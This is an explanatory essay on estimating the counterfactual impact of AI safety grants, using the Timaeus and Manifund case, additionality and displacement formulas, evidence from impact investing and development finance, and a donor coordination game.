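# Measuring the counterfactual impact of AI safety funding and research

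## What counterfactual impact means for AI safety work

The counterfactual impact of an action is the difference between what happens with the action and what would have happened without it. Funders, charities and economists use the idea to separate what a programme caused from what only came after it. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, people can apply it to grants, training courses, careers, research papers and the policies of AI companies. Philanthropists expect to put well over a billion dollars into the field in 2026, but nobody can yet observe whether the money makes a catastrophe less likely.

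A small grant shows how the question arises. In August 2023, four people gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues for six months of work on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. The four were "regrantors", people who decide how to give away a budget from the funding platform Manifund. The group became an organisation, Timaeus. It received $455,000 that autumn from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $3.5 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new research organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million.

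*When you donate can matter more than where* (Manifund, 2026) calculates what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a return of 53 times. At that rate, the first $143,000 grew to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting. But this only compares early funding with later funding. A startup's valuation reflects what investors would pay for its future profits, whereas a grant is a cost that somebody has agreed to bear. The calculation also leaves out what Hoogland would have done without the regrantors. Richardson's earlier review for Manifund of its own grants, *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), says that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, and that the grant let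 Timaeus start "several months sooner". Hoogland agrees about the timing, and is also "pretty sure" that Manifund's public backing helped Timaeus win the later funding.

### The definition

Let V stand for the value of everything that follows. The counterfactual impact of a grant is then

E[V | grant] − E[V | no grant]

where E is an expected value, the average over all the ways things could go, weighted by how likely each one is. The second term describes a world that nobody will ever see.

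Some invented numbers show how the formula treats a case like Timaeus. Suppose that value is proportional to the months the team works in the three years after the grant. With the grant, it works 36 months. Without it, there is an 80% chance that another funder steps in three months later, which leaves 33 months of work, and a 20% chance that the project never starts. The second term is 0.8 × 33 = 26.4 months, so the grant's impact is 9.6 months. Only 2.4 of those come from acceleration, meaning impact from making something happen sooner than it otherwise would have. The other 7.2 come from the 20% chance of no project at all. If the chance of later funding were 95%, the impact would fall by about half, to 4.7 months. The estimate depends almost entirely on the probability meant by "probably", and Richardson doesn't give a number for it.

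Evaluators of social programmes distinguish between inputs, outputs, outcomes and impact. Clark, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2004) illustrate these terms with an after-school programme in *Double Bottom Line Project Report*, a catalogue of methods for investors who want social as well as financial returns. The programme's inputs are money and staff time. Its outputs are results the organisation can count for itself, such as the number of children enrolled. Outcomes are the changes it hopes to bring about, such as better educational achievement, and impact is the portion of the outcome that would not have happened anyway. To measure impact, an evaluator might randomly assign children to this programme or a comparable one and compare their outcomes.

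In AI safety, salaries and computing time are inputs, and papers and trained researchers are outputs. An outcome begins when somebody else behaves differently. The glossary in the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* describes outcomes as "behavioral or organizational changes" in most cases, which would include an AI company adding a safety test before it releases a model. Manifund's 53-fold return is a ratio of one input to another, so it does not measure outcomes.

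A "no grant" scenario also has to specify what would have happened to the money and the people instead. Without Timaeus to fund, the regrantors would have given their money to someone else, and Hoogland's team would have found other work. Clark and colleagues describe impact methods as measuring gains over "the next best alternative", and the choice of alternative can change whether the measured impact is good or bad. In a comment on Braun's post *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris judged that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the workings of neural networks, was "probably pretty bad" for the field. His reason was opportunity cost, since the people who did it could have been doing something else. The research might well have a positive impact when compared with a world in which those people had never worked on safety at all.

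Counterfactual impact also differs from attribution, which divides credit for a joint result among its contributors. Manifund's 20% for Timaeus is an attribution. If a project needed both of its funders, the counterfactual impact of each is the whole project, but their shares of the credit must still add up to 100%. Shapley values, a tool from game theory, are one way to divide that credit.

### From money to risk

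A grant lowers the risk of catastrophe only if a series of other conditions also holds. One example is a hypothetical $1 million grant to a team that wants to build a test for deceptive behaviour in AI models.

1. Was the money additional? Additionality is the property of money that makes something happen which would not have happened without it. If there is an even chance that another funder would have paid, this factor is 0.5.
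2. Did the money add people or work? The team may hire researchers who would have done equally useful safety work elsewhere. That is displacement, which occurs when money or a person takes a place that another would have filled, or draws someone out of a place just as good. Say that 60% of the work is new: 0.6.
3. Would the result have come anyway? Say there is a 40% chance that nobody else would have built such a test in time: 0.4.
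4. Did anyone with power use it? Uptake is the use of a piece of safety work by someone able to act on it, such as an AI company or a government. Say 0.2.
5. Did that use lower the risk? Say that it cuts the probability of a catastrophe by one in 10,000.

The product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.0001, or 2.4 in a million. A team that reported only on uptake and its effect would get 20 in a million, more than eight times as much, even if everything it reported were true. Impact investors, who seek social benefit alongside profit, use the term "impact washing" for claiming more social impact than the evidence supports, usually to attract money or approval.

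With A for additional money, W for added work, R for a result that would not have come anyway and U for uptake, the general form is

impact = P(A) × P(W | A) × P(R | A, W) × P(U | A, W, R) × E[ΔV | A, W, R, U]

The vertical bar means "given", and ΔV is the change in value that follows from use. The formula is a simplification. It leaves out side benefits, such as the experience researchers gain on a project that fails. It also leaves out the money that a rival funder saves, which has value if it goes to other safety work.

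The conditions after the bar in each probability are easy to forget, but they can change the answer a good deal. Suppose companies adopt 20 of 100 safety results. Sixty of the 100 would have appeared without any grant, perhaps because companies needed them and would have produced them in-house, and these account for 16 of the 20 adoptions. Companies adopt only four of the 40 results that depended on grants, so the right figure for uptake is 0.1, and an estimate that used the overall rate of 0.2 would be twice too high. In other cases, the results that depended on grants may be more likely to succeed. A project may lack other backers because it is weak, which lowers its chance of later success, or because one funder knows something good about it that the rest do not, which raises it. Richardson points out that Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor behind Timaeus, had been Hoogland's mentor.

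All the factors except the effect on risk lie between zero and one, while the effect on risk can be negative. Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether an effect is good or bad. Luke Muehlhauser shows how it can lower a grant's expected value in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value drops to 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. Funders who bet on rare successes can tolerate many grants that have no effect, but far fewer that do harm.

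When a project's effect is negative, additionality makes the grant more harmful. One of Manifund's regrantors gave $200,000 to the research organisation Epoch AI to pilot a new benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. Richardson worried that developers could train models on such tests and so speed up AI capabilities. If that worry is right, the grant did the least harm in the case where Epoch would have found the money elsewhere.

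### Why nobody can measure the final outcome directly

An averted catastrophe leaves no outcome to measure, unlike an after-school programme, whose pupils' exam results can be checked when it ends. Funders who wait to see whether a catastrophe happens will find out too late to use the answer. Even in hindsight, the absence of a disaster would be little evidence that the research helped. If a body of research lowered the chance of disaster from 10% to 9%, there would probably be no disaster with or without it.

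The counterfactual impact of Open Philanthropy's favourite precedent is still uncertain after three decades. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. Its report reached Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose law funded the dismantling of more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn said that the report had an "astounding effect". Yet a footnote in the same Open Philanthropy post quotes a memoir by William Perry and Ashton Carter, who co-wrote the report. They recall that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter came to brief them. The foundations may have caused the law, hastened it or improved its drafting. Nobody knows how many terrorist bombs were prevented by dismantling the warheads.

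An investor can also never see both what happened and what would have happened otherwise, as ImpactAssets' *The Measurement Challenge* (2017) points out. Researchers usually get round this with a control group, and they can find one for some early links in the chain. A training programme, for example, can compare the people it accepted with applicants who scored just below the line for acceptance. This guards against a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes from whom the programme chose and not from what it did for them. The last link has no control group, because we can't observe what the AI companies would have done without the research.

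Any success is probably concentrated in a handful of projects. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) concludes that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". It could, if we knew reliably what would have happened to those few projects without the grants. But the verdict on three years of grants can depend on one project's unknown chance of later funding. If we treat dollars raised as a measure of value, we can apply the invented odds from earlier to the $32 million that Manifund credits to Timaeus. With an 80% chance of later funding, the first grant accounts for about $8.5 million, which is more than the whole regranting budget of $5.2 million. With a 95% chance, it accounts for $4.1 million, which is less than the budget.

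Experts also disagree about which projects count as successes. Shlegeris's doubts concern a research area close to Timaeus's own. In policy, Open Philanthropy could not tell in 2020 whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or push development towards states with lower safety standards. SFF now has a panel of nine outside participants to advise on such disputes. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), SFF's organisers consulted the panel in 2026 on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was "in live debate".

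### How much money the field has

Funders can at least count what they spend. In the edition of 1 November 2026, Manifund's bulletin gives these figures for the eight largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
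| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |

With five smaller funders included, the columns total roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share falls from about 72% in the first to 54% in the second. These are the compiler's best guesses, and the 2026 column is based partly on promises. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. The figure for Coefficient is firmer. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in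 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Coefficient calls the dollar figures "a proxy" in the same post.

Some of the money appears twice in the bulletin, because Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and has a separate row. Pooled funds also make the money harder to count. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the £27 million Alignment Project with backing from governments, foundations and companies including Anthropic, and the bulletin found no published breakdown for at least one of the backers.

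Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient as its sole initial funder and says the grant was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation. More funding for AI safety is probably coming. Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and new wealth from Anthropic's stock-market listing may soon bring in an "enormous influx" of philanthropic capital. As more funders look for good projects, it becomes more likely that any given project would have found another backer.

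## What impact investing found out about additionality

Investors have argued over additionality for longer than AI safety funders have. *Measuring the Impact of Impact Measurement* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) cites leading estimates that impact investors, who want a social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return, have more than $1.5 trillion in assets. Many of them expect to earn as much as they would elsewhere, which makes additionality hard to show. If an investment pays well, somebody with no interest in doing good would probably have made it.

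Paul Brest and Kelly Born (2013), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, split the impact of an impact investment into three parts. Enterprise impact is the social value of what the company does. Investment impact is what one investor's money adds to that value. Nonmonetary impact is whatever else investors and fund managers contribute, such as management advice, introductions to customers or a reputation that attracts other investors.

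A company that makes mosquito nets has enterprise impact if its nets, rather than a vaccination campaign running at the same time, cause malaria to fall. Its investor has investment impact only if the company got more or cheaper capital than it would have found elsewhere, and did more good as a result. An investor can therefore have no investment impact even if the nets save thousands of lives.

Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues (2020), in *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?*, put the distinction into a formula. A company's impact is A × q, where A is how much it produces and q is the good done by each unit. An investor can change either one, so for small changes

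investor impact ≈ q × ΔA + A × Δq

In their hypothetical example, a company sells 10,000 solar panels a year, each of which saves three tons of carbon dioxide over its life. If a $10 million investment lets the company make 10% more panels, the investor's impact is 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 tons. If the investor instead persuades the company to recycle old panels, which raises the saving per panel by 10%, the impact is also 3,000 tons (10,000 × 0.3).

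The first figure holds only if nobody else would have supplied the money. If there was a 70% chance that another investor would have done so, it falls to 900 tons. The second figure can still hold even if another investor would have supplied the money, as long as that investor would not have asked for recycling.

### Can an investor earn a market return and still add something?

Brest and Born argue that buying shares in large listed companies does not provide additionality. The buyer usually gets the shares from another shareholder, so the company receives nothing. The purchase also has little effect on the share price, because many other investors are ready to trade if the price moves away from what they think the company is worth.

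A concessionary investor accepts a lower return or a higher risk than the market would. Ordinary investors would not have offered the same terms, so Brest and Born think such an investment has impact "virtually by definition", provided the company can use the money well. They also warn that a subsidy can keep an inefficient company in business or drive out better competitors.

Private markets lie between these cases, because ordinary investors sometimes pass up a good investment there for a bad reason. They may not know about a company in a poor region, or may assume that anything sold as socially valuable must lose money. A fund's internal rules may exclude unusual deals. A small deal may cost as much to investigate as a large one, and in some countries investors worry about weak courts or about how they will ever sell their stake. An investor who overcomes these obstacles might earn a full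 return and still provide money the company would not otherwise have had. Brest and Born consider this most likely where an investor has special knowledge. Even then, they suspect that some investors who appear to earn market returns are making a hidden sacrifice by taking extra risk or paying for expensive research.

This kind of additionality shrinks as a field matures. Microfinance, which provides very small loans to poor people, began with grants, then moved to subsidised loans and investments. When the Mexican lender Compartamos Banco first sold shares to the public in 2007, investors wanted far more than were on offer, so an impact investor who bought shares was taking ones that others would have bought.

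In a reply in the same journal, Audrey Choi, a proponent of impact investing, questions whether additionality should matter so much. Choi would rather ask how to bring about change as widely and quickly as possible. Pension funds and endowments hold far more money than philanthropists, and Choi argues that if they help a useful company grow, it matters less whether a particular investment is additional. Choi also denies that sensible investments get funded automatically, because if they did, nobody would need venture capitalists to find promising companies that others have overlooked.

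The venture capital example is good, but it falls within Brest and Born's exception for investors with special knowledge. Choi's larger point is stronger when investments work together. A single investor who avoids a polluting company may have no effect, while a fifth of the market acting together might have one. Early investors can also introduce a company to conventional ones. *The Impact of Sustainable Investing*, a review across four disciplines, treats such "field building" as a separate route to impact, alongside choosing shares and pressing managers to change. But if a thousand investors each replace somebody else's money, with no further effects, their total impact is also zero. Whether there are further effects is an empirical question, and in 2020 Kölbel and colleagues found no evidence that investors change companies by setting an example to other investors.

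### A simulation in which nothing was additional

Development finance institutions (DFIs) are government-backed investors that put about $90 billion a year into projects in developing countries. They mostly invest on commercial terms, so critics keep asking them to prove that private investors would not have made the same investments. *The Elusive Quest for Additionality* (Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel, 2021) examines whether anyone could prove this, even with much better data than researchers usually have. It uses an artificial economy, where the true answer is known, to check whether standard methods can recover that answer.

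1. A computer generates a list of projects, each with an expected return adjusted for risk. Investors know this return. The researcher sees only the project's "characteristics", which predict the return with some error.
2. The DFIs choose first. They pick at random among the projects whose expected return falls within a certain band, until they run out of money.
3. Private investors look at what is left and fund every project with an expected return above their minimum, which is 2 in the model's units.

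The true degree of additionality depends on the range of returns the DFIs consider. Additionality is zero if they consider only projects with returns above 2, because private investors would have funded all of them, and complete if they consider only projects with returns below 2, because none would have gone ahead without the DFIs.

Carter and colleagues first added up the projects by country, for 90 countries over 20 periods, and estimated how much total investment rises with each extra unit of DFI investment. In the runs where DFIs added nothing, the right answer was 0, but an ordinary regression with no control for project quality gave an average of 3.5, as if DFIs had attracted a lot of private investment. In the runs where DFIs were fully additional, the right answer was 1, but the regression gave an average of −2.36, as if they had driven private investment away.

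The reason is that both kinds of investor respond to the same conditions. When a country has a good year, more projects clear the minimum, so DFIs and private investors both invest more there, although neither has caused the other to. DFIs that look for weaker projects find fewer of them in a good year, when private investors invest most. Controlling for average project quality made the errors smaller, but even a perfect measure of it left estimates of 0.21 and 0.75. Two more sophisticated methods that economists often use to study foreign aid also gave wrong estimates.

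In the next test, Carter and colleagues generated 6,000 individual projects in 12 countries and gave the DFIs enough money for 1,200. The DFIs chose among projects with returns between 2 and 4, all of which private investors would have accepted, so none of the DFI projects was additional. A researcher with a complete record of every investment could then use a project's characteristics to estimate the probability that its funder was private. If the researcher called a DFI project additional whenever this probability was below 50%, they would wrongly count 872 of the 1,200 projects, or 73%, as additional.

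Suppose ten nearly identical power plants are each good enough for a private investor. A development finance institution (DFI) funds eight, and private investors fund the other two. A researcher who later sees private money in only two of the ten may wrongly conclude that private investors don't want such plants, when the DFI had already funded the other eight. To judge additionality, the researcher needs to know what private investors would have done without the DFI, but the records show only what they did while it was there.

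The result depends heavily on the size of the DFIs' budget. When the simulated DFIs could fund 30% of all projects, they bought up everything in their band and looked fully additional. When they could fund only 10%, they left so many similar projects to private investors that a researcher would probably have reached the right conclusion. The opposite error occurred when characteristics were a poor guide to returns, because DFIs that were fully additional then seemed to fund the same sort of projects as everyone else. Some of the simulated datasets looked practically the same even though the truth about additionality was opposite, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

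In principle, a DFI could get round this with an experiment, by choosing at random among acceptable projects and following the ones it turned down. Carter and colleagues think such an experiment is unworkable, because the average deal made by European DFIs is worth almost $9 million and costs a lot to prepare.

### Asking the people involved

In practice, DFIs mostly support their claims with explanations and surveys, which Carter and colleagues trust little more than the statistics. The team that arranged a deal knows the most about it, but its pay may depend on how many deals it closes. Entrepreneurs tend to believe that their project would appeal to anyone, so they understate the DFI's role. But they may also say the DFI was indispensable, to be helpful, if they think an evaluator hopes to hear that. Private investors who hear about a successful deal tend to claim they would have made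 it too.

Evidence that seems stronger also has gaps. A DFI might point out that it lent for 15 years in a country where no bank lends for more than five, but the borrower might have managed with a shorter loan. Some development banks charge more than the market rate, reasoning that nobody would pay extra for a loan they could get elsewhere. But a government-backed lender also offers some protection from political interference, and a borrower may pay extra for that even when a private loan is available.

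Since proof is so hard to come by, Carter and colleagues suggest that DFIs estimate a probability. They should write down beforehand what would make additionality more or less likely, and how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. The expected impact of an investment is then

expected impact = Δ + πΩ

Here π is the probability that the project would not have gone ahead without the DFI. Ω is the good that comes from the project existing, such as its jobs and taxes. The DFI can claim Ω only if its money was additional. Δ is the good that the DFI does by investing differently from a private investor, for example by insisting on higher environmental standards, and it counts whether or not the money was additional.

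Suppose a DFI can fund either a factory in a country that other investors avoid or a power plant in a busier market, at the same cost. The factory has Δ = 2, Ω = 20 and π = 0.9, so its expected impact is 2 + 18 = 20. The power plant has Δ = 5, Ω = 60 and π = 0.4, so its expected impact is 5 + 24 = 29. The power plant is the better choice, even though somebody else would probably have built it. The factory would be better only if the power plant's π were below 0.25. If the DFI knows only that this π is between 0.2 and 0.5, the power plant's expected impact is between 17 and 35, so either project could be better.

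A rule that allowed only investments with proven additionality would have rejected the power plant. In a companion post, the Center for Global Development's *The Elusive Quest for Additionality* (2018), Carter calculates that a DFI that turns away ten deals, each with a 50% chance of being additional, loses on average five that would have brought in new investment. The argument is convenient for DFIs, and Carter was working for the British one, CDC Group, by the time the paper came out. It also depends on how scarce money is. Carter and colleagues think that DFIs often lack viable projects, in which case rejecting a deal may leave money idle. A funder with more good proposals than money has to compare each deal with the next best one.

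### What happened to listed companies

Most of the evidence on whether investors change what companies do concerns listed shares. The most common strategy is to sell, or never buy, shares in companies that do harm. Selling passes the shares to someone who probably cares less about the harm, so it can work only by lowering the share price. A lower price raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors, so the company will find fewer projects worth starting.

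Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much socially conscious investors raise a company's cost of capital by avoiding its shares. The result depends on the share of stock market wealth these investors hold (less than 2% in America), the share of companies they avoid (about a quarter), and the correlation between the returns of "dirty" and "clean" companies (very high). Because the correlation is so high, other investors can swap clean shares for dirty ones at little risk and need hardly any discount to do it. The cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point, which is $4,400 a year on a $100 million project.

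The result depends on how much money counts as socially conscious. In *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview about an earlier version of the paper, Berk said that a trade group's much higher estimate would raise the effect to 8 basis points, which is still small. Berk and van Binsbergen also tested the prediction on companies that joined or left the index that the world's largest social index fund follows, and found that their share prices and cost of capital hardly moved.

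Other researchers have found larger effects in particular markets. Among the studies that Kölbel and colleagues review, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) found that shares in tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies returned 2.5% a year more than comparable shares, which suggests that moral objections had kept their prices down. But Teoh and colleagues (1999) found that the boycott of apartheid South Africa had no visible effect on prices. Theorists also disagree about how many investors it would take to change a company's behaviour. In one numerical example, 20% of investors must apply the same screen before a company will make reforms that cost 5% of its yearly cash flow. In another model, it takes 8% to bring about investment in climate technology, while Berk and van Binsbergen argue that a significant effect takes more than 80% of the market. Kölbel and colleagues found no study that traced the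 effect of investors' choices through prices to better company behaviour.

Hartzmark and Shue (2026) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that if divestment did raise companies' cost of capital, the effect could be harmful. They measured how companies' greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output changed with their cost of capital. The fifth of companies with the highest emissions became cleaner when capital was cheap and dirtier when it was expensive, while the fifth with the lowest emissions barely changed. They attribute this to cleaner production costing a lot at the start and paying off slowly, so a company short of money keeps its old methods.

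In Hartzmark and Shue's 2024 draft, the average brown company emits 261 times as much as the average green one of similar size. They compare the insurer Travelers, which emitted about 33,000 tons of carbon in 2021, with the building materials maker Martin Marietta, which emitted 5.1 million. If Martin Marietta gave up the efficiency gains it had made since 2016, it would add about a million tons a year, or 30 times Travelers' total emissions.

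Here the sign of the effect is uncertain even though researchers can measure the outcome, which they can't in AI safety. But the study doesn't show that sustainable investing has made pollution worse. Hartzmark and Shue inferred companies' reactions from other financial shocks, such as a good or bad year for the whole industry, and took no position on whether sustainable investors have changed the cost of capital. If Berk and van Binsbergen's figure is right, both the harm and the benefit are negligible. A large enough rise in the cost of capital would also shrink a polluting company, reducing both its output and its total emissions.

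Kölbel and colleagues found much better evidence for engagement, in which shareholders vote, meet managers or criticise a company in public. Five studies measured how often companies did what shareholders asked. Success rates ranged from 18% (2,152 requests, 1999–2009) to 60% (847 requests, 2005–2014). Two of the studies also found that the companies' environmental and social ratings rose afterwards.

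These success rates probably overstate how many reforms the shareholders caused, because some companies would have made the change anyway. Companies agreed more often when the reform was cheap or when they already had good ratings, and outside pressure seems least necessary in those cases. Still, engaged shareholders ask for specific changes, so researchers can at least check whether those changes happened.

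### What happened in private funds

Impact investors should have a better chance of additionality in private markets, where small and young companies often struggle to raise money. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compared 159 impact funds with about 4,500 ordinary venture capital and growth funds. The impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points less a year, after adjusting for industry, region, starting year and whether the fund was its manager's first, second or later one.

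Barber and colleagues also estimated how much return investors had been willing to give up in advance, since the low returns could have been merely a disappointment. Using about 24,000 investment decisions from 1995 to 2014, they estimated how strongly expected returns and a fund's social aims each attracted investors. The ratio of the two showed that investors accepted expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower in exchange for impact. Development organisations and foundations were among the investors willing to do this.

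By Brest and Born's reasoning, people who make such a sacrifice should be supplying money that companies could not have found elsewhere. In *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?*, Cole, Jeng and colleagues (2023) found that impact investors went to poorer areas and newer industries more often than traditional investors, took more risk and waited longer for their money. But they found only limited support for the claims that impact investors backed companies traditional investors would have refused, or that they widened companies' access to money afterwards. Jason Rittenberg, in a commentary on the paper, notes that impact investors rarely invest without traditional investors alongside them, and takes the findings to mean that most of the deals would have happened anyway.

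Both results can be true. An investor who accepts a low return gives something up, but the company may get the same amount of money on better terms and do what it would have done anyway. The investor may also have chosen badly or paid too much. A financial sacrifice is therefore weaker evidence of additionality than Brest and Born's "virtually by definition" suggests. Equally, the presence of ordinary investors in a deal does not prove that they would have invested without the impact investor. The Packard Foundation once put $1 million of equity and a $10 million low-interest loan into a sustainable forestry firm to show mainstream investors that it could make a profit. If that worked, the later investors would look like evidence against the foundation's additionality even though its investment had attracted them.

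Researchers can check bonds more crudely, by looking at what the money paid for. *Additionality* (Breitenfellner and Gohm, 2025) cites an analysis by Lam and Wurgler of green bonds issued by American companies and local governments. Only 2% of the money went to projects with new green features. The rest refinanced debt or paid for work already under way. *Additionality* also reports that none of seven major green bond standards requires issuers to assess additionality.

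Two recent studies suggest that impact investors may affect how a company behaves more than whether it gets funded. Lerner, Lithell and Phillips (2025), in *Impact Investing and Worker Outcomes*, used confidential US census data to follow companies after they received investment. Companies backed by impact investors more often hired women, members of minorities and people with low previous earnings, and distributed pay rises more favourably to these workers. They also performed worse than companies with traditional investors. Selection may explain some of these differences, because impact investors favoured companies that already had more diverse staff.

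Colonnelli and colleagues avoided selection effects by running a randomised trial with 163 social enterprises in India. All took a course on measuring impact. A randomly chosen group also received individual help, surveys of their customers, workers and suppliers, and a report on the results. By July 2024, firms without the extra help had raised about $38,000 more than at the start, and firms with it had raised $43,000 more than that. In a separate experiment with 223 investors, a high figure for the benefit to customers raised interest in a start-up about as much as profitability did, while a general statement of good intentions made little difference.

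So investors do respond to numbers about impact. But the number in the experiment measured enterprise impact, meaning how much customers gained over their next best alternative. It didn't measure what would happen if investors kept their money. We also can't tell from the trial whether the extra $43,000 was new to social enterprises as a group, or came from investors who would otherwise have backed a similar firm that had no impact report.

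### From investments to grants

A grant is the most extreme form of concession, because the funder gets nothing back. No profit-seeking investor would have paid for Timaeus's first six months of research, so Brest and Born's objection to market-rate investing does not apply. But Richardson thought it likely that another philanthropist would have paid for it a few months later. For a safety grant, π in Carter's formula is the probability that no other funder steps in, which can't be estimated from the first funder's willingness to lose all its money.

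Philanthropists face obstacles much like those that make private investors miss good companies. A large foundation may find a $100,000 grant too small to be worth investigating, or may not know anyone who can judge an unusual research idea. A regrantor who has worked with the applicant can evaluate the proposal with little effort. Kölbel and colleagues found that outside money matters most to the growth of small, young companies. This gives some reason to expect more additionality from the first grant to a new group than from the fifth grant to an established one, though Timaeus was small and new too.

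Δ also applies to AI safety funding, because a funder that pays sooner, gives useful advice or lends its reputation may add value even when someone else would have provided the money. For example, Hoogland believes that Manifund's public support helped Timaeus with later funders.

The simulation gives researchers reason to be careful with AI safety's funding records. Coefficient Giving supplied most of the field's money in 2025. When no other funder has supported a certain kind of project, the others may have no interest in it, or Coefficient may have funded such projects before they could. The records would look much the same in either case, even if Coefficient were entirely right about which of its grants were additional.

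Other parts of the investment literature apply less well to philanthropy. A researcher can estimate the minimum return that private investors demand, but philanthropists have no common minimum, so it is harder to predict what they would have funded. Carter's case for accepting deals of doubtful additionality is also weaker for grants, because a DFI usually gets its money back and can reinvest it, while a foundation can give away each dollar only once.

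The simulation also assumes that private investors have enough money for every project that meets their standard. If a DFI takes one of these projects, the money they save funds nothing else in the model, because they have already funded all the others. Carter and colleagues note that when private money is limited, a DFI can push a private investor out of one deal and still increase total investment, because the investor moves on to another. Philanthropists' budgets are also limited, so a grant that displaces another funder can still lead to more safety work elsewhere.

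## Whether a safety grant adds money or replaces it

The value of a grant that displaces another funder depends on what that funder does with the money it saves. Let p be the chance that another funder would have paid for the project, v the project's value per dollar, and v′ the value per dollar of what the other funder does with the freed money. If nobody else would have paid, each dollar of the grant adds v. If somebody else would have, the project happens either way and each dollar adds only v′. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

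value per dollar = (1 − p)v + p·v′

With v = 10, v′ = 6 and p = 0.7, a dollar is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. A funder who ignored displacement would value it at 10, and one who treated displaced money as lost would value it at 3.

Displacement reduces the grant's value per dollar by p(v − v′), which is 2.8 in this example. There is no reduction if the other funder's next project is just as good. If the other funder never spends the money, v′ is zero and the grant loses 70% of its value. If the other funder spends it on something harmful, with v′ = −5, the grant is worth −0.5 per dollar, even though the project it paid for is excellent.

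A funder also has to compare the grant with its own next best option. If this option is worth 8 per dollar and nobody else would pay for it, the funder should choose it over the better project, because 8 is more than 7.2. The two are equal when p = (10 − 8)/(10 − 6) = 0.5, so the better project is the right choice only if another funder is less than 50% likely to pay for it.

Speed can reverse this. Let a be the value per dollar of starting sooner than the other funder would have allowed:

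value per dollar = (1 − p)v + p(v′ + a)

If the project loses 2% of its value for each month of delay, and the other funder would have taken six months longer, then a = 1.2. The grant is now worth 7.2 + 0.84 = 8.04, slightly more than the alternative.

### Funders waiting for one another

The formula takes p, the chance that another funder would pay, as given, but p depends on what other funders expect. Suppose that two funders, Alice and Bob, both value a project at 10. Each also has a second choice, which they value at 8 and the other funder values at 6, and each can fund only one project. If both think the other is 70% likely to pay for the shared favorite, both will fund their second choice. The shared favorite then gets no money, so the true p was zero.

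The total value in Alice's eyes is:

| | Bob pays | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays** | 17 (they split the cost) | 16 |
| **Alice waits** | 18 | 14 |

When two donors, Alice and Bob, favour the same grant, Alice does better by waiting if Bob is going to pay and by paying if he isn't. Bob is in the same position, so each wants to convince the other that they won't pay. *Philanthropic coordination*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how donors may even rush to fund their second choices so that somebody else has to fund the shared favourite.

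GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, described the same problem in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). It said that neither donor has a reason to be honest about their plans, and proposed that they tell each other and pay half each. In the table, splitting the cost this way gives each donor 17. Waiting also harms the applicant, who can't promise anyone a job until a funder commits. Applicants also have a reason to be vague about their other prospects, since a funder who hears that another is interested may step back.

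The problem is worse when one funder is much larger than the rest. In 2014, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, expected to give GiveWell's top charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. If it had waited until the end of the year and topped up each charity to an exact target, it would have offset each individual's gift by giving that charity less, and individuals would have had no say in where the money went. Good Ventures therefore announced its grants before most individuals gave. The economist S. Nageeb Ali raised the same concern in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote up, saying that donors have less reason to give if a large funder fills whatever gap they leave.

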